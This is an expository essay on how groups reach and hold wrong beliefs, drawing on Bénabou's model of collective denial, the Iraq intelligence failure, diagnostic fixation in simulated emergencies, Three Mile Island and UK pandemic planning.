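The news about the project is good with probability q, and the project will then be worth θH to each member if everyone works on it. Otherwise the news is bad and the project is worth θL. A share α of each member's payoff depends on her own work, and the remaining 1 − α on her colleagues'. She also feels hope or dread about the payoff she expects, and s measures how much these feelings matter to her. When the news is bad, she can face it and stop working, or deny it, feel hopeful and keep working.

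If θL is negative, colleagues who carry on after bad news do damage. A group member who accepts the news must also face that damage, so her colleagues' denial gives her a stronger reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Suppose that five partners have a project for which q = 0.8, θH = 2, θL = −2 and α = 0.2. Working costs each partner 0.1, and s is 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, future payoffs count as much as present ones and denial takes no effort. Bad news arrives, and one partner considers what to do:

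| | Her partners face bad news | Her partners deny bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff she expects if she faces it | 0 | −1.6 |
| Payoff she expects if she denies it | 2 | 1.2 |
| Increase in what she expects | 2 | 2.8 |
| Value of the extra hope (s × increase) | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Real cost of denial | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better choice | Face it | Deny it |

If all the partners accept the news, they stop working and nobody loses anything. If her partners keep working, she expects to lose 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 through their work, even if she stops. If she denies the news, she loses 0.1 in wasted work and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in damage from her own work, whatever the others do.

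How much hope a partner gains from denial depends on her habits, because the model assumes that people know how honest they usually are with themselves. A partner who normally faces bad news trusts her belief that the news was good, so she expects 2. One who normally denies it knows that her optimism isn't evidence of good news, so she falls back on the original odds and expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Denial is still worth more to her than to a partner in a realistic group, because the truth is so much worse.

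The general condition is:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side of the condition is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they cannot fully trust their own optimism, which is 0.8 in the example. The right side is the additional loss a realist faces when everyone else is in denial, which is 1.6. When the condition holds, the same group can settle into either realism or denial over a range of s, here from about 0.18 to 0.25. The partners all face the news when s is below this range and all deny it when s is above.

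Denial does not spread in this way if θL is positive. A sports team may benefit from everyone's effort even when it will probably lose, so one player's unrealistic optimism improves the others' situation and makes the truth easier for them to accept. Bénabou calls this kind of optimism group morale. His model can therefore explain why confidence might help some of the teams that Choi and Kim surveyed and ruin others.

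The model also redefines cohesion as sharing the consequences and being unable to leave easily, whether or not members like one another. Flowers and Leana compared friends or classmates with strangers, but participants in both studies had little to lose together, so the results do not count against this version. Leaders matter because their decisions usually affect subordinates more than subordinates' decisions affect them, so a manager's denial spreads down the hierarchy.

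The evidence for Bénabou's explanation is indirect. In experiments he cites, people adjusted their beliefs less after bad news about their intelligence ranking than after good news. Another study compared managers who turned mortgages into securities with lawyers and financial analysts who worked outside the housing business. The managers were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the housing bubble before the 2008 crisis and slower to sell as prices fell. They seem to have believed in the market they were promoting, but this does not show that they got the belief from their colleagues. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such self-deception across a whole firm or market.

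### What survives, and the case of Iraq

Among Janis's conditions, directive leadership and poor procedure have the best support, and there is some evidence that the defects he listed lead to worse outcomes. Pressure on dissenters and self-censorship were also associated with poor decision-making in the company teams. The claims with the least support are that groupthink requires cohesion and that all its symptoms belong to one syndrome. Even so, official investigators still use "groupthink" to refer to the whole theory.

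In July 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee published its findings on why American agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, told reporters that the agencies had suffered from "collective group think" (PBS, 2004). They had treated ambiguous evidence, such as purchases of equipment that also had civilian uses, as proof of weapons programmes. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the programmes existed were lying or uninformed. The agencies also failed to use their procedures for challenging assumptions, including devil's advocates, which Janis had recommended.

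The committee named four signs of groupthink: examining few alternatives, gathering information selectively, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalisation. These four signs fall well short of what Janis required. The analysts also worked for several agencies, which could record their disagreements in the main intelligence assessment. The Air Force did, objecting that Iraq probably did not intend its small drones mainly for biological weapons.

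Joint fixation describes much of this failure better. The committee traced the analysts' assumption to shared experiences. Iraq had lied about its weapons before, the agencies had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and critics had recently blamed them for missing the plot behind the 11 September 2001 attacks. Analysts with the same history were likely to make the same error, even without wanting to please one another. The agencies completed the main assessment in under three weeks and did not send it to outside experts. A senior official later told the committee that such experts would have agreed with it anyway. He treated this expected agreement as a reason to skip a check that might have shown whether the assessment was right.

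The word "groupthink" appeals to people partly because it can mean many things. Aldag distinguishes several uses, from relying too much on agreement to Janis's complete theory. In its loosest sense, groupthink is whatever went wrong in a group before a bad outcome, so every failed group decision is an example. Aldag also thinks people still use the word because the stories about it are vivid and easy to follow.

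Groupthink may also appeal to officials as an explanation because it spreads responsibility across everyone involved. Roberts called the Iraq case "a global intelligence failure", and BASIC (2018), a security think tank, notes that the UK's Butler inquiry also identified groupthink in British intelligence. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, used the word 15 times while giving evidence to Parliament about the government's response to Covid-19. According to Aldag, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury objected that blaming groupthink hid the real reasons for the government's mistakes.

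## How a team locks onto a wrong diagnosis

American intelligence agencies held a wrong belief about Iraq for years, but a surgical team or control-room crew can lock onto a wrong diagnosis within minutes. The diagnosis usually starts as a reasonable guess.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, set two conditions for calling a mistake fixation. The behaviour must persist, and people must have had opportunities to revise their view, meaning signs that could have corrected them if they had noticed and understood them. Fixation therefore doesn't include a doctor missing a disease because she has never heard of it.

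In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation. In "this and nothing else", people repeat the same action or recheck the same reading, although it doesn't help. In "everything but that", they consider many explanations except the right one and jump from one action to another. In "everything is OK", they explain away signs that something is wrong. After the Kegworth pilots shut down the healthy engine, they came closest to the third pattern, because they thought they had dealt with the fault.

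Fixation is more likely in what researchers call garden-path problems, where early signs point strongly to a plausible wrong answer and the signs of the right one are weaker and come later. The end of the shuddering at Kegworth was one such misleading early sign.

Hindsight distorts judgments about fixation, as it does those about groupthink. *Perspectives on Human Error* (Woods and Cook) describes a study in which anaesthetists tended to rate the same care as substandard if they read that the patient had come to harm, and as acceptable if they read that the patient had not. Simulators reduce this problem because researchers choose the fault and the evidence in advance and present the same ones to every participant.

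### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked breathing tube

Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied 39 anaesthesia residents as they handled the same emergency in a fully staffed mock operating theatre, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. In the scenario, described in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), each resident took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed, and soon saw her blood oxygen falling. The cause was mucus partly blocking her breathing tube. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant were also plausible, but there was evidence against each. Some air still got through, which gave the resident time to think, but treating the wrong problem brought no lasting improvement.

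Rudolph recorded what the residents said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, then went through the video with them. She sorted them into four groups:

| Way of working | Doctors | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
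| Jumping between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The last three columns are averages. Only seven of the 39 doctors solved the problem, and all seven were in the adaptive group.

The fixated doctors thought of other explanations, nearly four on average, but they kept returning to their favourite. They often repeated the same step instead of taking one that could have ruled it out. The largest group had the opposite problem, which Rudolph calls "diagnostic vagabonding". These 17 doctors considered slightly more diagnoses than the adaptive ones but took fewer than half as many steps to test each. Thinking of a blocked tube, for example, doesn't help a doctor who moves on without passing something down the tube to check.

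Earlier researchers generally recommended considering more alternatives as the cure for fixation. That would have done little for the doctors who jumped between diagnoses, since they already had plenty of ideas.

Rudolph developed the four groups by studying these same doctors, so the differences in diagnoses and steps partly follow from how she sorted them. The difference in results is more informative, although two of the nine adaptive doctors also failed. Anaesthetists learn about blocked tubes in training, and Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in reflection and communication rather than weak technical knowledge.

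### How confidence changes the use of evidence

Morrison and colleagues turned these observations into a mathematical model of a single doctor. She has a leading diagnosis, and P, a number from 0 to 1, represents how plausible she finds it. She gets evidence about that diagnosis by working through its tests and treatments. Meanwhile, an alternative gradually becomes more plausible, and if it overtakes the leading diagnosis, she switches to it.

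The evidence available to her is C:

C = P₀ + S(A − P₀)

P₀ is how plausible the diagnosis was when it became the leading one, and S is the proportion of its steps that she has completed. A is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. At first she has learned nothing new, so C equals P₀. Once she has completed every step, the evidence is conclusive, so C equals A.

How much weight she gives the evidence, w, depends on how confident she already is:

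w = (1 − P)ᵉ

The exponent e sets how much a doctor's confidence reduces the weight she gives new evidence. If e is 0, she gives it full weight however sure she feels. If e is 1 and her confidence is 0.8, she gives it a weight of only 0.2.

She then forms a new view of the diagnosis, N, and her confidence moves towards it:

N = wC + (1 − w)

dP/dt = (N − P)/2

The expression dP/dt means the rate at which P changes per minute. Two similar equations describe her progress through the steps and the plausibility of the alternative, Q:

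dS/dt = (1 − S)/8

dQ/dt = min(1, 2 − 2P) × (1 − Q)/4

The alternative diagnosis gains plausibility because the patient's problem remains unsolved, but it gains more slowly once the leading diagnosis's plausibility (P) rises above 0.5. When the alternative's plausibility (Q) exceeds P, the alternative becomes the leading diagnosis, the doctor starts on its first step, and another alternative begins to gain plausibility from zero.

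Comparing three doctors who differ only in e shows what it does. Each started with a confidence of 0.5 in a wrong diagnosis, has completed half the steps and now has a confidence of 0.6. The evidence, C, is 0.25 for all three.

| e | Weight on the evidence | New view, N | What happens to her confidence | How she works over the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | Falls quickly | Jumps between diagnoses |
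| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.53 | Falls slowly | Adaptive |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Rises | Fixated |

In the full simulation, the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. The doctor with e = 0.5 gives up the first after about four minutes. She eventually reaches the fourth and keeps it because her confidence grows as the tests begin to confirm it.

When e is 1, the equations for N and dP/dt reduce to:

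dP/dt = (1 − P)C/2

Neither 1 − P nor C can be negative, so this doctor's confidence never falls, however bad the evidence. Her confidence in a wrong diagnosis starts at 0.5 and reaches about 0.93 after 25 minutes.

The doctor with e = 0.15 is the most open to evidence, and she fails too. She drops the first wrong diagnosis after about two and a half minutes, but she also drops the right one before finishing the tests that would confirm it. She then goes through one wrong diagnosis after another.

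Some stubbornness is useful because a doctor has to keep a diagnosis long enough to collect the evidence to test it. Working faster can make up for a lack of commitment. When Morrison and colleagues let the doctor with e = 0.15 complete her steps quickly enough, she kept the right diagnosis. They also warn that training people to avoid fixation could make them more likely to jump between diagnoses, which was already the more common failure in Rudolph's simulator.

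### Ignoring evidence and misreading it

The formula for N rests on the strong assumption that the part of the evidence the doctor discounts, 1 − w, counts as full support for her diagnosis. If she ignored that part instead, it would leave her confidence unchanged, and the formula would be N = wC + (1 − w)P. Even the doctor with e = 1 would then slowly lose confidence in a wrong diagnosis, because C would be lower than P. In this model, then, fixation requires people to treat contrary evidence as support for their view.

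In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family doctors a simulated patient, a 60-year-old man with chest pain who thought he had pulled a muscle while lifting a washing machine. Other facts pointed to a heart problem, which no doctor could safely rule out. Even so, 47 of the doctors diagnosed only a muscle problem, and 45 of those sent him home with painkillers. The doctors' experience made no difference.

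The researchers later asked 52 of the doctors how they had interpreted each fact. The man's pain stopped when he rested, which suggests a heart problem. Among the doctors who had asked about this, 12 of the 15 who had allowed for a heart problem interpreted it that way, compared with 3 of the 13 who had not. Nine of those 13 thought it wasn't evidence either way. The pain had also spread to his right arm, an uncommon sign of a heart attack. Of the 24 doctors in the muscle group who knew this, 16 misread it as evidence against a heart problem.

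These interviews took place after the doctors had made their diagnoses, so they can't show whether diagnosing a pulled muscle led doctors to misread the signs or misreading the signs led them to that diagnosis. But Kostopoulou and colleagues describe an experiment that controlled people's beliefs. Participants judged a legal case with evenly balanced evidence, plus a DNA test that either incriminated or cleared the defendant. The DNA result changed how they rated unrelated evidence, such as an eyewitness's reliability, compared with their ratings before they knew about the case.

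The evidence therefore supports the idea that belief affects interpretation, but it doesn't establish the exact equations. Nobody has measured e in a real doctor. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of the model could also reproduce what Rudolph saw. For instance, a doctor who is slow to think of alternatives would look fixated even if she weighed the evidence fairly.

### What a team adds

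People can become fixated without a team. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), Schwid and O'Donnell tested ten residents, ten university faculty and ten private practitioners on a computer program that simulated several emergencies. Of these anaesthetists, 63% made a fixation error, and only 40% correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction. Fewer of Rudolph's residents fixated (28%), but this doesn't show that fixation is more common among people working alone, because Schwid and O'Donnell's participants faced several emergencies and so had more chances to make the error.

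*No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) describes how psychologists can also produce fixation with laboratory puzzles that tempt people into the wrong approach. Explaining joint fixation therefore requires explaining why teammates fail to correct the person who is wrong.

The model covers one doctor, although Rudolph's residents had staff around them. But its equations suggest how colleagues could help or do harm. A colleague who proposes another diagnosis makes that diagnosis more plausible, which would help a fixated doctor but distract one who keeps switching between diagnoses. Colleagues who share the work could speed up the tests. A colleague who agrees with the leading diagnosis increases the doctor's confidence in it. If that confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, alternatives gain plausibility half as fast.

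In *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, Gurtner, Bizzari and colleagues (2009) gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency in which some symptoms suggested a wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis unaided, eight found it with help and six missed it.

The results did not support the researchers' expectation that groups would do better if they considered more information. Groups were more likely to find the diagnosis if members explained their reasoning aloud and addressed the whole room. This fits Rudolph's finding that many doctors with plenty of ideas still failed. This correlation doesn't prove that talking this way causes success, since a group on the right track may have more reasoning to explain.

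The study also found that a team can lose information without disagreement or fear. A physician would read the patient's chart but fail to mention a crucial fact in it, and the others would assume that the chart contained nothing important. Teams often divide up knowledge and rely on each member for part of it, which psychologists call transactive memory. Gurtner and colleagues call this failure "illusory transactive memory", because the group believed that someone had dealt with the chart when they had never discussed its contents.

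This silence did more harm than an unmentioned fact in a hidden profile because it also falsely reassured the others. One of them might have thought to check the chart if nobody had opened it.

Because the wrong diagnosis implied that the patient's two lungs would sound different, several physicians also reported a difference, although the sounds were identical. A colleague has no obvious reason to doubt such a report, and may mistake the physician's expectation for independent evidence.

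If team members share a diagnosis and the observations that seem to support it, a newcomer has an advantage. After 25 minutes, the fixated doctor in the model gives new evidence a weight of only 0.07. A newcomer with the same e and an initial confidence of 0.2 in that diagnosis would give the same evidence a weight of 0.8. She loses much of this advantage if the team first persuades her that its diagnosis is right.

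Studies of nuclear power crews suggest the same. In 1987, Woods and colleagues compared several simulated and real emergencies and reported that it was mainly people with a fresh view of the situation who noticed and corrected a crew's wrong assessment. But newcomers also tend to arrive late, when there is more evidence that something is wrong, so the original crew might sometimes have found the mistake soon afterwards without them.

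A team can also survive a wrong diagnosis if it treats the danger directly. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which an infusion device was supposed to control the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure. The device sounded an alarm because someone had left a valve in the tubing closed. When an anaesthetist opened the valve, the drug ran freely into the patient, but the device detected no separate drops and repeated the alarm as if nothing were flowing. The patient's blood pressure fell, so the anaesthetist switched the device off, but the drug kept flowing.

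The team then searched for the cause of the low blood pressure. They looked at the device, saw that it was off and ruled it out. They noticed the nearly empty bag only when they went to hang another beside it. By then they had given the patient the right drugs to raise her blood pressure, and she came to no harm. They were wrong about the device, but they treated the blood pressure itself, which they could measure correctly.

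### Three Mile Island

The crew at Three Mile Island did not have a correct measurement of what mattered most. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

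The operators had no gauge that showed how much water covered the reactor core, so they relied on the water level in the pressuriser. This tank is connected to the cooling system and normally holds a cushion of steam above its water. A high level in the tank usually means the system has plenty of water. But the open valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor lost water.

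The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water. Within about five minutes of the first fault, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from another because they believed the system had too much water, when it had too little.

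The crew had an explanation for most of the signs that reached them:

| Sign | Actual cause | How the crew understood it |
|---|---|---|
| The pressuriser's water level was high | Steam was pushing water into the tank | The system had too much water |
| The relief valve's light had gone out | The controls had signalled the valve to close | The valve had closed |
| The pipe beyond the valve reached about 140°C | Hot water and steam were still escaping | The valve had a known leak, and the pipe was still cooling after the valve had opened |
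| Pressure rose in the reactor building | The escaping water had burst a tank inside the building | A steam generator was leaking |
| Pressure in the cooling system stayed low | The system was losing water | They had no good explanation |

The first two signs supported the crew's belief, and the light was especially misleading because it did not depend on the valve's actual position. The third sign, a hot pipe, was the best warning they had and should have revealed the fault. But the owners had run the plant for some time with a leak at or near that valve, which in effect taught the operators to ignore a hot pipe. In a separate fault, closed valves had cut off the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the crew took eight minutes to notice.

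This was joint fixation, and Woods and colleagues list the accident among those in which the operators seem to have failed to revise their view. It meets their two conditions, since the belief persisted and the crew had repeated opportunities to correct it. But the operators did not need to pressure one another to agree, because they had the same training and were looking at the same instruments.

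An earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supports this explanation. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer. That crew also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor had been running at low power, the core was undamaged. Two crews who had never worked together made the same mistake, so another operator with the same training would probably not have helped either crew much.

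Brian Mehler, a supervisor for the next shift, helped end the leak at Three Mile Island. He arrived at about 6 a.m. and looked at the readings. At 6:22, he had the crew close a backup valve in the leaking line, which stopped the water from escaping. People often cite this as proof that a newcomer can see what a team has missed.

A fresh view was not enough for George Kunder, a senior member of the plant's technical staff who had arrived before 5 a.m. He realised that he had never seen such a high pressuriser level together with such low pressure, but he did not work out that the valve was open. The crew's reason for closing the backup valve is also uncertain, because Edward Frederick, one of the operators, gave two accounts of it to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In one, the newly arrived supervisor suggested it, and in the other, the crew could think of nothing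 else to try.

Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not fully correct the crew's diagnosis. Pressure began to rise, which was good evidence that the relief valve had been open. If it had been open since 4 a.m., the reactor had lost a great deal of water. The crew did not accept this implication, and nearly another hour passed before they turned the emergency water back up. About half of the core eventually melted.

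Frederick's second account also suggests that a crew can test an alternative diagnosis without believing it. Closing the backup valve was quick and easy to reverse. If the operators had closed it when they first saw the hot pipe, they would have stopped the leak while still thinking that the relief valve was shut.

### Control-room crews after the accident

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry gave operators detailed emergency procedures listing what to check and do at each step. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested how crews coped when those procedures did not fully cover the problem. Up to 11 crews from each of two American plants took part in two simulated emergencies, which produced 38 cases across four scenarios. Most crews had four or five members.

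Most of the nuclear crews did well, but in each scenario at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Rudolph's residents failed much more often, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and the nuclear crews had procedures to guide them.

Two of the scenarios included a leak through the same kind of relief valve that had stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979. The crews were deliberately cooling the reactor, which lowers pressure much as a leak does. Most crews worked out that the cooling could not explain everything they saw. But two crews that had a leak at first attributed its effects to the cooling and decided against starting a safety system by hand. They had a ready explanation that was partly true, as the Three Mile Island operators had.

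Another scenario showed that missing one early alarm can lead a crew to miss other evidence. Reactor coolant was leaking into a separate system that removes leftover heat, and an alarm for that system sounded among many others shortly before the reactor shut down. Five of the 11 crews noticed it, and all five then checked the system's instruments and found abnormal readings, although no procedure told them to look there. The other six crews were unaware of the alarm, and five of them also missed the abnormal readings.

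Roth and colleagues found that in one of those six crews, somebody had called out the alarm when it sounded, but nobody followed it up. When an instructor questioned the crew afterwards, every member said they had known nothing about the alarm, so calling it out had not made it part of their shared picture.

A crew that misses an alarm in a crowd of others has not yet had a fair chance to revise its view, so the miss is not fixation. But it can lead to fixation by leaving the crew with a wrong explanation and little reason to question it. Four of the six crews identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker elsewhere in the plant, telephoned with news of it or a strong clue. Of the two crews that received no such call, one traced the leak by asking where the water collecting in a tank could be coming from, and the other never found it.

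## When joint planning fixes the wrong picture before the crisis

The crews at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse made the same mistake because both had learned in training to fear a full pressuriser. A national plan can likewise give thousands of people in dozens of organisations the same wrong picture, years before anything goes wrong.

Planners can't prepare in detail for every crisis, so they often agree on one scenario to coordinate their preparations. Organisations then buy equipment for that scenario, watch for signs that it is coming and rehearse it in exercises. Each step is sensible, but each makes the scenario harder to question. An exercise that reveals a shortage of hospital beds within the scenario still can't show that a different disease is coming. When early signs of something else appear, people who have rehearsed together may all misread them in the same way. By then, changing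 the plan also means replacing equipment, training and guidance.

### One scenario for four governments

In November 2011, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* set out a "reasonable worst case" based on influenza in the 20th century. Up to half of the population would have symptoms, and up to 2.5% of those would die. For the UK's 67 million people in 2020, that meant up to 837,500 deaths.

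The Department of Health admitted that such assumptions were uncertain, but wanted local planners and central government to use the same ones to avoid confusion. In team research terms, it was trying to make their mental models more similar. It succeeded, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all adopted the strategy.

The strategy was still the UK's only plan for a pandemic when Covid-19 arrived. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The official risk assessments contained two worst cases for infectious disease:

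| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026). That is about a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new disease.

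Officials had based the lower figures on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Their expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. Officials still used the SARS-based estimate as their worst case.

The two scenarios also differed in what planners thought they could do. The influenza figures left out measures to control the disease because the effects of those measures were hard to predict. The 2019 figures for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would stop it. Planners were therefore considering either a disease too widespread to stop or one they expected to stop while it was small, and Hallett found that Covid-19 fell between the two.

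Having four governments did little to expose this gap. Officials based Scotland's risk assessment on the UK's, substituting Scottish population figures. Wales relied on the UK assessment and Northern Ireland followed the same approach, so the governments' agreement was about as informative as one government's opinion.

They also shared a belief that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The risk assessments repeatedly said so between 2008 and 2019. When Hallett asked for the plan, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own work. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

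### Two exercises in 2016

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, health services, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Because it started so late, participants could not practise stopping the disease early.

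The Cygnus report still concluded that British plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. In February 2017, a ministerial committee agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with different characteristics and consider more radical ways to control transmission.

The committee created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work. The board's plan covered hospitals, social care, deaths, staff absences and draft laws, but left out the different scenarios and the radical measures. This is some of the best British evidence of entrenchment, because ministers had asked for a broader picture and a body set up for influenza left it out of its plan. Lack of staff may also explain the omission, since an official warned that summer that the health department had not committed enough resources to the programme.

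The UK had already rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, health officials spent a day on Exercise Alice, which dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from a few hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts (Public Health England, 2023). Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether Britain could require people to isolate, perhaps in hotels.

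The action list, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), included a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department assigned none of the 12 actions to anyone and never completed these two. According to government records, no minister received a copy of the exercise report until December 2020.

The two exercises together contained much of what the UK needed to consider. Alice raised quarantine and testing for a few hundred people, while Cygnus dealt with a disease that reached millions. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined them and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. This resembles a hidden profile, except that most of the people who might have combined the facts never met. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of Alice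 until 2022. Its chief executive told Hallett that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

### What failed and what still helped

| Planning assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody could contain a new virus abroad or on arrival, and local measures would do little to slow it nationally | South Korea and Taiwan limited its spread with testing, tracing and quarantine |
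| A plan for influenza would adapt to other respiratory diseases | The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy |
| Healthy people would carry on with normal life, and the government would rely mainly on voluntary compliance | The government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020 |
| Outbreaks of other new diseases would involve a few hundred cases | The UK had to build mass testing and tracing during the pandemic |

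Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that assuming the disease would spread was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. This view is convenient for Hancock, who was in charge of the strategy for 18 months before he abandoned it, but the argument is sound. An influenza plan that included mass testing and isolation would have been useful against Covid-19.

The assumption was more reasonable for influenza. People with influenza tend to infect others within about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time. The mistake was to treat a feature of influenza as a feature of all pandemics. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only partly agreed with Hancock's criticism, because a country also needs a plan for when containment fails.

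Some of the preparation helped. The UK had a stockpile of masks, gowns and other protective equipment, and the health department's most senior official said it never ran out nationally, although some hospitals and care homes ran short. Officials had drafted emergency laws and done some work on managing large numbers of deaths. Scientists had also designed research projects that they could start quickly in an outbreak. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such projects.

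Preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal also helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, studied supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines. But this work had taken people away from pandemic planning. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus remained incomplete.

Leaving these tasks unfinished would have hurt the UK in an influenza pandemic too, so choosing the wrong scenario can't explain the whole failure. Planners had seen from Cygnus that social care would struggle if hospitals discharged patients into it, but they failed to act on that danger. Marsden (2026), in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*, reports the inquiry's finding that social care was an "afterthought" when the pandemic began.

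### Whether it was groupthink

Ten witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, told the inquiry that groupthink was partly to blame. Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, a historian of public health, explicitly rejected the idea. Hallett agreed with the ten, but she used a much looser definition of groupthink than Janis's. She took it to mean that people in a group "think about the same things in the same way". That is close to saying only that they think alike, and it doesn't explain how they came to do so.

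Her evidence points to the way government obtained advice. Officials set the questions for the expert committees, and those questions filled the agendas. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses, said she had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing wider matters. The physicians who took a colleague's silence to mean that the patient's chart contained nothing important made a similar mistake, and neither mistake required pressure to agree.

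Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired Barclay's committee, defended its narrow role, arguing that a government advisory committee should answer the questions it receives. This arrangement can work if somebody else is responsible for checking that those questions are the right ones. Hallett found no body that coordinated scientific advice on preparedness between emergencies.

Outside praise made the shared belief look more accurate than it was. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world for preparedness and first for responding quickly to an epidemic. Hancock said he had been told the UK was one of the best-placed countries. But the UK was mainly prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy, and the index did not reveal that strategy's flaws.

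### What else was different in South Korea

South Korea's MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards, the country added isolation rooms and extra hospital capacity and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected its first Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and soon began to find and isolate people who might be infectious. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and restricted travel early.

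David Heymann, an epidemiologist who advised the inquiry, said that officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus if they had the right infrastructure. British officials had some of the same evidence. In 2005, the UK's Health Protection Agency had reported that tracing and quarantine controlled SARS without a vaccine or a rapid test. But South Korea had a recent and painful reason to act on what it knew.

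The comparison can't isolate the effect of planning, because the countries differed in other ways. South Korea had roughly five times as many hospital beds per person as the UK. Its first large outbreak centred on a religious group, and officials could trace the members from a list, while travellers brought the virus into the UK more than a thousand times in early 2020. South Korean officials could also use phone and bank-card records to trace contacts. They had gained some of these powers because of MERS, so this difference was partly a result of planning. But many South Koreans also remembered MERS and may have been quicker to wear masks and cooperate.

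South Korea was also lucky in its choice of scenario. Like the UK, it had prepared for a repeat of an earlier outbreak, and the next pandemic happened to come from the same family of viruses South Korea had prepared for. If the pandemic had spread mainly through mosquitoes, contact tracing would have helped much less. South Korea's laboratories would still have been useful, which is an argument for investing in equipment and skills that suit many diseases.

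A country that has planned for influenza can still change its response when a different virus arrives, as New Zealand did. It had no MERS outbreak and entered 2020 with an influenza plan, but in March it switched to trying to eliminate Covid-19 and largely succeeded that year. Its isolation and few early cases gave it more time to change course than the UK had.

### What the UK changed afterwards

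In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry concluded that all four governments had done too little, too late. This fits the idea that a wrong plan slowed them down, but poor leadership or weak data could also have caused the delay.

In their responses to Hallett's first report, the governments promised new plans and exercises. The Scottish Government (2026), for example, had promised to join Exercise Pegasus, a UK-wide rehearsal held in autumn 2025. Ministers based Pegasus on an imaginary enterovirus, one of a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. Participants practised the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, so unlike Cygnus, it covered the period when a country might still stop an outbreak. A minister told the UK Parliament that a recovery phase would follow in 2026.

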